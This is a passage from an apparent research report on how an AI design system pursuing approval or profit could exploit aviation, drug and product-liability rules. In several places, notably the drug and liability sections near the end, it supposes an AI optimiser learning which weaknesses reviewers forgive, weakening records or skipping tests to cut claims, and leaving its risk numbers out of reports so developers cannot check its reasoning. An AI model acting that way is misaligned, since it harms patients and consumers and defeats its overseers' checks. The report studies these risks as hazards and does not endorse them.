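Aviation rules already cover tools that write software. Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is reliable enough for the job. A tool that writes unchecked level A code needs the strictest of the five qualification levels, which is about as demanding as level A itself. The requirements are much lighter for a tool that can only miss errors, such as a program that measures test coverage.

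A large language model could hardly meet the strictest level today, because its developers have no requirements to which they could trace its billions of numerical weights. A company can avoid the problem by treating the code the model writes as a draft and verifying all of it. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) likewise says that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such checks in safety-related work, the company should qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk.

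This suits a restricted designer, which can know nothing about the organisation while other people verify the software. It also limits the savings, because verification usually takes most of the effort on level A software.

A company might then want a second AI system to do the checking. DO-178C allows tools to replace a human verifier, but two copies of one model may misread a requirement in the same way. As in the permit office, a second check helps much less if it is not independent of the first. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to running several separately written programs and taking a vote. They found that no practical experiment could justify assuming, at very high reliability, that the programs fail independently.

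### Machine learning on board

An AI designer that writes ordinary code comes under the tool rules. Different rules will apply when the product itself contains a trained model, such as one that recognises a runway in camera images. DO-178C fits such a model badly because nobody writes the detailed design, and an auditor cannot trace a weight back to a requirement. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a machine-learning workflow can still satisfy the 26 objectives for level D.

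Since 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, have worked on a standard that would go further, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The draft allows these models no higher than level C. The developer has to control the quality of the training data and show that the model performs well enough for its function, instead of tracing each part of the design.

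The standard is late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot. In August 2025 it was aiming to publish in June 2026, but the target later moved to the third quarter. In late October 2026, the committee's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A companion report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is due in mid-2027.

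EASA is writing its own rules in parallel. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to apply the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate with no person present, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

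Until these rules are final, a company that wants to fly a trained model has to negotiate its means of compliance with the regulator case by case, much as Joby did for its air taxi. A restricted designer could avoid many of these negotiations by using conventional software wherever it works well enough, because accepted rules for it are already written.

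## Drug development aimed at approval

Aviation regulators examine how a company writes its software because tests alone can't give them enough evidence. Drug regulators can rely much more on tests, since a clinical trial can often show within a few years whether patients do better on a drug than without it. But the company developing the drug, called the sponsor, usually designs and pays for the trials, and some trial designs are more likely than others to lead to approval. Approvability is the probability that a regulator approves a product, as distinct from how safe or effective the product is. A sponsor can raise it by improving the drug or by choosing a more favourable trial design.

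### From molecule to label

Suppose a company has a molecule that might help people with heart failure. It tests the molecule in cells and animals, and then needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to give it to people. In a phase I trial, the company checks safety in a few dozen volunteers. In phase II it looks for signs of benefit in a few hundred patients, and in phase III it tries to confirm the benefit in hundreds or thousands. The company then submits its results to the FDA, whose reviewers often reanalyse the patient data.

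The regulator has little effect on the choice of molecule, but influences almost every later decision:

| Decision | If the company only wants to know how well the drug works | If it wants approval |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Who would take the drug? | Which patients are most likely to give a clear result? |
| Endpoint (the outcome measured) | Do patients live longer or feel better? | Which outcome will the FDA accept, and how soon can we measure it? |
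| Comparator | Is it better than the best current treatment? | Is a placebo enough? |
| Sample size | How precisely do we need to know the effect? | How few patients give a good chance of a significant result? |
| Statistical plan | Which analysis is least biased? | Which analysis has the FDA accepted before? |
| Meetings with the FDA | Have we missed a hazard? | What would make the agency refuse? |
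| Label | What do doctors need to know? | How broad a claim will the FDA allow? |

Decisions like these determine how often trials lead regulators to approve useless drugs and reject good ones (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019).

The endpoint makes a big difference to our heart drug. The company could measure how far patients walk in six minutes. If these distances have a standard deviation of σ and the company hopes to detect an average improvement of δ, the number of patients it needs in each group is about

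$$n=\frac{2(1.96+1.28)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 1.28 from wanting a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement. If σ is 100 metres and δ is 30 metres, each group needs about 234 patients. By a similar calculation, a trial to detect a fall in three-year deaths from 20% to 17% needs about 3,500 per group. Patients may care more about survival, but the walking trial is 15 times smaller and could finish years earlier. The company therefore wants to know whether the FDA will accept a walking test.

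A company can often learn what evidence the FDA will accept from the agency's published guidance, which covers many diseases, and its list of accepted endpoints. The company can also ask the FDA, which meets with sponsors before phase III to discuss trial design.

An answer from the FDA isn't always final. In February 2026 the agency refused to review Moderna's seasonal flu vaccine, objecting that the comparison vaccine was not the best available standard of care. According to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, Moderna's chief executive replied that the comparison vaccine was FDA-approved and that the agency had agreed to the study before it began. A week later the FDA agreed to review the application with the same trial data, on the condition that Moderna run another study in older adults after approval.

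Trials with easier comparators are more likely to report favourable results. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 64% of trials reporting a significant result had tested the treatment against a placebo or no treatment, compared with 40% of the other trials. This doesn't prove that the comparator made the difference, because the trials with significant results were also larger and more often funded by industry, and sponsors may use placebos where no good treatment exists.

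### Surrogate endpoints and Aduhelm

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval pathway has let it approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug's effect on a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The sponsor must then confirm the benefit while selling the drug. The FDA also accepts some surrogates for regular approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study that found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals of new uses based on surrogates.

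Surrogates save time but can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting fewer sudden deaths. A large trial then found that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths.

The best-known dispute over accelerated approval concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two phase III trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. More complete data suggested that a high dose slowed decline by 22% in one trial but showed no benefit in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

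At that meeting, FDA officials said they were not using amyloid as a surrogate. In June 2021 the agency nevertheless gave the drug accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid. Three of the advisers resigned. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisers. In December 2021 the European regulator's drug committee recommended refusing approval. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, largely restricted coverage to patients in trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024, before finishing the confirmatory study.

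Lecanemab, a later antibody that also clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a phase III trial. This gives the FDA's defenders some evidence for using amyloid as a surrogate, but it doesn't establish that aducanumab worked, because a surrogate can be reliable for one drug and not for another.

The American and European agencies disagreed about the same molecule and the same trials, so even a designer with perfect knowledge of amyloid could not have predicted both decisions from biology. Regulators also disagree about cancer drugs. In research reported in RAPS's *Study*, other regulators approved drugs that the FDA had approved first, but used different legal routes and standards of evidence.

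### When testing a useless drug pays

Suppose a sponsor knows that its drug does nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the regulator approves it anyway, *V* the profit from approval and *C* the cost of the trials. A sponsor that cares only about money gains from testing the drug if

$$pV>C$$

The usual test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. Half of these false results make the drug look harmful, so a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial. If approval is worth $2 billion, the sponsor gains on average from any trial that costs less than $50 million. If the regulator requires two independent successes, the chance falls to 0.0625% and the expected gain, before costs, falls to $1.25 million, which is probably less than any pair of phase III trials would cost.

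*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows that a regulator can keep out every sponsor with a bad product by setting the test's false-positive rate at the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. In slides for a 2017 course, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov calculated this rate for an average drug by dividing an average phase III cost of $119.2 million by an assumed profit of $802 million, which gives 14.9%. The most profitable tenth of drugs have sales 5.5 times the average, which lowers the rate to 2.7%. By these estimates, even one test at the 2.5% level strongly deters sponsors with bad products.

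Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, were less reassured, because a bluffing sponsor would choose cheap trials and a lucrative market. They assumed $50 million for all phase III work and calculated the expected profit from a placebo under three simplified approval rules:

| Rule | Chance of approving a placebo | Approval worth $1bn | $10bn | $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
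| Two trials must both succeed | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
| One trial must meet a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | +$450m |
| One success in two trials is enough | 4.94% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

The last rule is looser than normal FDA practice, but they note that the agency approved aducanumab after one success in two trials.

Profits also affect what share of approved drugs work. In another of their examples, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, sponsors of useless drugs expect to lose money, so they don't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, they expect to make $40 million per drug, so they do. If 20 useless drugs are then tested for every effective one, about 56% of approved drugs will be useless. The trial is equally strict in both cases, so its false-positive rate alone is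 a poor guide to the quality of approved drugs.

Sponsors rarely know that a drug is useless, and the model leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay. Aduhelm earned very little despite its approval. But companies have many abandoned drug candidates, and Bates and colleagues worry that a loose approval standard would encourage trials of a large number of them.

Sponsors also choose the size of a trial. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, added this choice to the model and found that a sponsor whose product is worse than existing ones picks the smallest trial the regulator permits. A larger trial would cost more and be more likely to show that the product is worse. A minimum sample size therefore deters sponsors from seeking approval for inferior products, as well as making the results more precise.

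Bates and colleagues would let a sponsor's permitted profit rise with the evidence, measured by an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 for a useless drug. A sponsor could earn up to its trial cost multiplied by the score, so on average a useless drug would make no money. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extended this to evidence that arrives in stages, as it does under accelerated approval. If a trial programme costs $50 million, the regulator might allow $500 million of profit when the score first reaches 20, and another $2.5 billion when it reaches 100. A useless drug has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the first level and a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the second. Its expected profit before trial costs is therefore at most $25 million from each level, which together only cover the $50 million spent. The FDA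 doesn't cap profits, so this would require a very different law.

A system could find the bluff without a model of any individual reviewer, using a published significance threshold, a market forecast and a price quote for the trial. Withholding institutional knowledge therefore wouldn't stop a restricted designer from making this calculation if its objective were profit.

### One trial by default

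American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and for decades the FDA generally took this to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that Congress changed the law in 1997 to let the agency accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

On 18 February 2026, FDA commissioner Martin Makary and a senior official, Vinay Prasad, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency's default requirement for a new drug would be one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. The agency issued revised draft guidance on 22 June and took comments until 22 September. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a sponsor relying on one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or "strong" confirmatory evidence. When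 final, the guidance will replace a document from 1998.

Confirmatory evidence can include animal studies, results from related drugs, or data from ordinary medical care. The FDA can still ask for more trials if the drug's mechanism is unclear, or if the trial has a weakness or measures a short-term or surrogate outcome, according to Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard*.

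The FDA's one-trial policy was a smaller change in practice than it sounds. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of supporting studies had been one since 2017. One pivotal trial has long been usual for cancer drugs. A drug developer quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s.

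Makary and Prasad argue that two poor trials can give false assurance, and that scientists now understand much better how drugs work. They also expect lower costs to lead to more new drugs. Critics such as Deva Puranam, a former industry quality official, fear that the FDA will mistake chance results for breakthroughs. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials also objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy.

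Makary and Prasad are right that a second trial won't correct a misleading endpoint that both trials share. For trials of equal quality, however, a second success removes most chance findings. Much therefore depends on how well confirmatory evidence replaces the second trial. If a fraction *q* of the useless drugs that pass the trial also obtain acceptable confirmatory evidence, the expected value of testing a useless drug is

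$$0.025\times q\times \$2\text{ billion}=q\times \$50\text{ million}$$

Makary and Prasad put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. At $30 million, the bluff is profitable if *q* is above 60%, or above 12% if approval is worth $10 billion. For review to be as effective a safeguard as a second trial, *q* would have to be 2.5%. Sponsors select much of the evidence they submit, so *q* will be low only if reviewers look for what was left out.

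There is a good argument for accepting more false positives for some diseases. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against that of rejecting good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which they treated as having no existing therapy, they calculated an optimal false-positive rate of 27.9% instead of 2.5%. But at that rate, testing a useless drug with a $2 billion market would be worth an expected $558 million before costs. Bates and colleagues object that a later calculation of this kind ignores how sponsors would respond.

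On the day of the announcement, the investment bank RBC Capital Markets wrote in a note, quoted in BioSpace's *It's Official*, that the change could improve drugs' chances of approval. The change did not make any drug safer or more effective. The policy could also change again, since Prasad has left the agency and, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, the administration withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November.

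### What sponsors' p-values show

If sponsors manipulate results to get approval, there should be signs of it around the 5% threshold for the p-value, which measures how surprising a result would be if the drug did nothing. Adjusting an analysis or choosing what to report until the p-value falls below the threshold is called p-hacking. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) looked for signs of it in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry, using 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 phase II and phase III drug trials.

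They found no cluster of results just inside the threshold, although earlier studies of academic journals had found one. (They had excluded Colgate-Palmolive, which reported exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, almost certainly by mistake.) But in phase III trials by smaller companies, the number of results jumped at the threshold and stayed high beyond it. This suggests that some companies had not reported failures.

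The share of industry results that were significant also rose, from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III. For universities, government agencies and other sponsors outside industry, the share stayed at about 35%.

An innocent explanation is that companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II. To test this, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials with later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II result, and used this to predict how many phase III results should be significant:

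| Sponsor | Rise in significant results from phase II to III | Left unexplained by dropping weak drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 percentage points | 3.4 points, not statistically significant |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 percentage points | 18.4 points, statistically significant |

Dropping weak drugs therefore explains almost all of the rise for the largest companies, but less than a third for the others. Smaller companies may have more to gain from one approval and less reputation to lose. But the unexplained part doesn't measure misconduct, because the method assumes that similar drugs get equally strong results in both phases. Phase III trials usually have more patients, and the same effect in a larger trial gives a smaller p-value. If trial size were the whole explanation, it would also have to account for why so little of the rise is unexplained for the largest companies.

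A sponsor could drop weak drugs to spare patients a pointless trial or to avoid the expense of a failure. Either way, the published results come from drugs and trials that sponsors selected with the FDA's approval threshold in mind.

### Predicting approval

Investors and drug companies would like to know in advance whether a drug will be approved. Andrew Lo, Kien Wei Siah and Chi Heem Wong published a model for predicting this in 2019. They built it from commercial records of more than 6,000 drug-disease pairs, using over 140 features of the drugs and their trials. Given one drug that was later approved and one that was not, the model ranked the approved drug higher 81% of the time using information from phase III, and 78% using information from phase II. Guessing would give 50%. Novartis later ran an internal contest to improve on a version that scored 78%, and the two winning teams reached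 88% and 84%.

The most useful features in the 2019 model included trial results, whether trials had finished, how quickly they recruited patients, earlier approval for another disease and the sponsor's record. Trial results give some information about pharmacology, while recruitment speed and the sponsor's record probably give more about how well a company runs its projects. The model captures only a little about the FDA, because sponsors abandon most failed drugs before the agency makes a decision, sometimes for commercial reasons.

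Other researchers have tried to base their predictions more closely on biology. HINT, a 2022 model by Tianfan Fu and colleagues, combines the structure of the molecule, the disease and the rules for admitting patients, but it predicts whether a trial will succeed, not what a regulator will do. Later projects have much more data. CTO, a dataset released in 2024, covers about 125,000 trials, with outcomes inferred partly from news reports and sponsors' share prices. A model trained on share prices may partly learn what investors believe about a drug. TrialBench, published in 2025, assembles 23 datasets for eight prediction tasks, one of which concerns approval.

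Researchers could test whether a model has learned agency behaviour by giving it trial results and including only drugs that reached a decision. They could then use it to predict each agency's decision on drugs where the FDA and the European regulator disagreed, such as aducanumab. A model that had learned only pharmacology would have to predict the same decision for both agencies.

Better data for such a model are now available. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters explaining why it had not approved applications, and it has since released more. These letters help honest sponsors avoid mistakes. A restricted designer trained on them would also learn which weaknesses reviewers notice. It would learn which ones they tend to forgive from applications that were approved despite similar weaknesses.

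### AI in the FDA's own reviews

In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model, which its staff can use to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code. In December 2025 the agency added tools that can carry out multi-step work, including parts of reviews and inspections. Using them is optional, and people still decide whether to approve a drug, just as people still decide whether to grant a permit in permit offices that use AI tools.

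The FDA's early claims about Elsa, its AI tool, were mostly about speed. One official said that a task that used to take three days now took minutes. CNN reported in July 2025 that some employees had seen Elsa invent studies. A reviewer who checks for invented studies can catch them fairly easily, but would have to read the original reports to notice that a summary had left out an important side effect.

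The FDA says its AI tool, Elsa, is not trained on the data companies submit. Elsa could still change what makes an application approvable, for instance if clearly organised reports lead to better summaries. It would be a more serious problem if sponsors wrote submissions to sway an automated reviewer.

In January 2025, the FDA issued separate draft guidance for sponsors that use AI to produce evidence about a drug. Under the draft, a sponsor should explain what question the model answers, how much the decision depends on the model, and why its output is credible. The draft does not cover drug discovery, so a restricted designer that only proposed molecules would fall outside it.

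### Where the two objectives pick different trials

The two possible heart-failure trials show how much the objective matters. Suppose each patient costs $50,000, so the walking trial costs about $23 million and the survival trial about $350 million. The company believes the drug has a 60% chance of improving walking as much as it hopes and a 30% chance of reducing deaths as much as it hopes. Assume for simplicity that the drug otherwise has no effect on the outcome measured. Allowing for missed effects and false positives, the walking trial then has about a 55% chance of success and the survival trial about 29%.

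Approval is worth $2 billion to the company. If the FDA accepts either endpoint, the walking trial has an expected profit of about $1.08 billion and the survival trial about $225 million. The company would prefer the survival trial only if it thought the chance of the FDA accepting a successful walking trial was below about 23%. To choose, it must predict what officials will do, and that requires a human model.

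A designer trying to help patients would worry that the drug might improve walking and still shorten lives. This happened with flosequinan, a heart-failure drug that the FDA approved in 1992 after trials showed that patients could exercise more. The manufacturer withdrew it the next year, when a larger trial found more deaths among patients who took it. The designer would probably choose the survival trial, or start with the walking trial and insist on a survival trial before wide use. The designer could compare the two trials using medicine and statistics, without predicting what the FDA would accept.

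Random assignment of patients and accurate records make a trial more useful to doctors and more likely to pass review. Stricter approval requirements can also lead companies to produce evidence that doctors need. In 2008 the FDA told makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to show that their products did not cause an unacceptable increase in heart disease. Companies ran large trials mainly to meet this requirement, and in 2015 one of these trials found that empagliflozin reduced deaths from heart disease.

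## Legal liability as a cost in design

A drug, a car or a fuel tank can injure someone long after a regulator has approved it. The injured person may sue, and a court then decides whether the design was acceptable. Companies expect some lawsuits, so they can treat future payments as a cost of the design, like steel and labour. To estimate that cost, a designer has to predict what injured people, lawyers, judges and juries will do.

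### The Hand formula and the risk-utility test

The best-known rule for when a precaution is due comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a New York pier and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, because her attendant had gone ashore the day before. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that a barge will break away, the loss *L* if it does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

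$$B<P\times L$$

Hand put no figures on any of these. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left open whether harbour custom allowed attendants to go ashore at night. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

A designer can usefully compare the extra cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. If a $60 guard reduces the expected loss from $100 to $50, it prevents only $50 of expected loss, so the formula does not require it.

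American courts use a similar comparison, the risk-utility test, to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under an influential 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and omitting the alternative made the product "not reasonably safe". The court weighs the danger the alternative would remove against its cost and any loss of usefulness. Courts in some states ask instead, or as well, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

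A restricted designer could apply the Hand formula if it were given a price for each kind of injury. The formula's other two terms, the chance of an accident and the cost of a guard, are engineering questions that don't depend on which judge hears the case.

### What the company expects to pay

Now suppose an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest acceptable design, counts only what the company itself will pay. Its expected liability for each unit sold is

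$$E=p\,[\,q\,(S+M)+D\,]$$

Here *p* is the probability that a unit harms someone, *q* is the probability that the harm leads to a successful claim, and *S* is the compensation. *M* is the average punitive damages in a successful claim, which are extra payments to punish and deter. *D* is the average cost of legal defence per accident, which the company pays even when it wins.

If a machine has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $100 per machine, so a $60 guard that prevents it is worth fitting. But if the company pays for only 40% of such harm, because some victims never sue and others can't prove the cause, its expected liability is $40 per machine, leaving aside defence costs and punitive damages. The optimiser therefore omits the guard. Over a million machines, the company saves $20 million, and the ten or so people who are hurt bear $60 million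 of uncompensated harm.

Defence costs and punitive damages can reverse the decision. Defence costs of $1 million per accident add $10 per machine. If one successful claim in ten also brings punitive damages of $30 million, that adds $12, bringing the total to $62, and the optimiser fits the guard. If only one in twenty does, the total is $56 and the optimiser leaves the guard off, so the decision depends on a guess about how often juries will award punitive damages.

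Payments can also be a bad guide to how serious a harm is. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains that compensation for a death mainly replaces the family's lost income. After a fire in a Ford Pinto, a jury awarded $2.5 million in compensation to a badly burned passenger and $600,000 for the driver, who died. An optimiser that learned from those awards would rate a fatal crash as better than one that left someone badly burned.

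### Lowering the number of claims instead of the risk

So far the optimiser has taken the chance of a claim as given. If it can change that chance, it may drop the guard even where the company starts out paying for all the harm it causes. Suppose it can spend $5 per machine on measures that halve the share of harm the company pays for:

| Choice | Company's cost per machine | Expected harm per machine |
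|---|---|---|
| Fit the guard | $60 | $0 |
| Omit the guard and pay for all the harm | $100 | $100 |
| Omit the guard and halve the payments | $5 + $50 = $55 | $100 |

Poor records could reduce the company's liability, because an injured person would struggle to show that a safer design existed or that the company knew of the danger. The company could also write its terms of sale so that disputes go to private arbitration, or to a court where awards tend to be small. The system would find these options using the same knowledge of courts that it needs to estimate liability honestly.

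Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence, for example by telling jurors they may assume the evidence was unfavourable, but it is much harder for them to punish a company for never running a test.

The ignition switch in several small General Motors cars could slip out of position, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from working. In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it didn't report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, until 2014. In the meantime it settled some claims confidentially. A memo advised staff to keep terms such as "defect", "safety", "serious" and "you're toast" out of their reports. Viscusi suspects that fear of lawsuits produced this culture, though he acknowledges that nobody has established the link.

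In theory, a court can correct for missing claims by dividing the harm by the chance of detection. If only 40% of victims of our machine win a claim, each winner should receive $25 million in total, including punitive damages. The expected liability then returns to $100 and the optimiser fits the guard. Viscusi notes that courts have not adopted this method. The method also requires the court to know the chance of detection when the company made its decision. If the court assumes 40% but the system has reduced the chance to 20%, the expected liability falls to $50 and the optimiser leaves the guard off.

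### The Ford Pinto memo

In the popular version of the Pinto story, Ford calculated that paying for lawsuits would be cheaper than repairing a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. EBSCO's reference article on the case still describes a 1973 report this way. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the scandal famous, and claimed that Pinto crashes had caused 500 burn deaths by conservative estimates. A companion piece, *11 vs burn death* (1977), printed the figures from Ford's memo:

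| Item | Number | Value each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of altering cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137 million** |

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the popular version in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. He found that the memo addressed fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and that Ford had written it for NHTSA, which was considering a new rule. According to Overlawyered, a blog critical of lawsuits, the memo covered American cars in general, which would explain the 12.5 million vehicles. Schwartz counted 27 deaths from Pinto rear-end fires, according to WardsAuto.

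The memo compares the cost of the design change with the harm to society, not with Ford's liability. It includes all 180 deaths and has no estimate of how many families would sue. Its main fault is the low value it uses for each death, $200,000. Viscusi traces this figure to typical court awards, though it also matches an estimate NHTSA published in 1972 of what a traffic death costs society. The benefits would have exceeded the costs at any value above about $689,000 per death.

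None of this clears Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank. Harley Copp, a former head of its crash testing, testified that executives knew the test results and knew of cheap remedies but went ahead with production. A different memo, used as evidence in a later case about a Ford Mustang II, recommended delaying fuel-system safety measures until 1976 to save $20.9 million. It is much closer to what people believe the rollover memo contained.

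The Pinto jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the court later reduced to $3.5 million.

### How jurors treat a cost-benefit analysis

Viscusi ran experiments to find out whether jurors punish companies for analysing risk at all. In the first, which he reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a company that could have changed a car's electrical system for $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths. The company didn't make the change. A court had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages. Viscusi varied what analysis the company had done, and tested two more versions on a further 206 people:

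| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

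At $3 million per life, the change would have cost $40 million and prevented $30 million of harm. Under the Hand formula the company had no duty to make it, yet jurors set the largest median award against the company that used this value. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million acted as an anchor, a number that jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously.

Hindsight probably contributes. In an escalator case, Judge Frank Easterbrook observed that an injured passenger appears in court as "a person, not a probability". Jurors can see who was hurt, but not the other customers who would have paid for the safer design or been hurt by it. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than members of the public. Better jury instructions may not close this gap. In an experiment he described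 in *Punitive Damages* (2002), participants did not follow model instructions designed to produce efficient awards.

These participants read short descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear both sides and argue with each other. Richard Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputed the case for reform that Viscusi and a colleague had based on related research. Multinational Monitor (1999) reports that Exxon funded Viscusi's work on punitive damages in 1998 while fighting a $5 billion punitive award, but it does not connect the money with these experiments.

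Real cases offer some support. Viscusi counts ten punitive awards of at least $100 million against the big American car makers, and in five of them the plaintiffs used a company's risk analysis against it. But such cases reach court only when a company decided against a safety measure and someone was then hurt, so the count omits analyses that led a company to adopt a safety measure, such as a better door latch.

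A restricted designer that openly minimised cost plus expected harm would produce, for every design, the kind of document that angers jurors. A system with information about how jurors react might learn to reason the same way but leave the numbers out of its report, which would make its reasoning harder for its developers to check.

### When following the rules is a defence

The American Law Institute's summary of American law treats a product that violates a safety regulation as defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. Compliance counts as evidence in the company's favor, but a court can usually still find the design defective, because the regulation may be old or set only a minimum. When Ford designed the Pinto, for example, the federal fuel-system standard did not include a rear-impact test.

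Congress wrote this principle into the vehicle safety statute, under which meeting a federal standard does not exempt a company from common-law liability. Similarly, a building official's approval of a permit does not excuse a violation of the code.

Compliance can be a full defence where federal law displaces state law (pre-emption). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it let a patient sue over a drug's warnings, even though the FDA had approved the label, because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warnings itself. The court also applied pre-emption to vehicle rules in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), barring a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because the regulator had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds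 of restraint.

State law can also give compliance more weight. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard covering the risk, although the injured person can try to show that the standard was inadequate. Compliance may also protect a company from punitive damages. Viscusi describes a Texas case in which a court overturned punitive damages against Ford over a seat-belt part because NHTSA had found similar parts acceptable.

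A designer can read these rules in statutes and judgments. It is harder to predict whether a particular court will find a standard inadequate, so institutional knowledge still affects how the designer estimates liability for a design that complies with every regulation.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike the risk-utility test, this definition does not mention the cost of a safer design.

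Several provisions reduce what a company can gain by keeping poor records. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

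If a refusal to disclose raises the chance of a successful claim from 20% to 80%, the expected liability for our machine rises from $20 to $80, and the $60 guard becomes the cheaper choice. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal. A system that avoided running a test that might produce damaging evidence could still benefit, unless another rule required the test.

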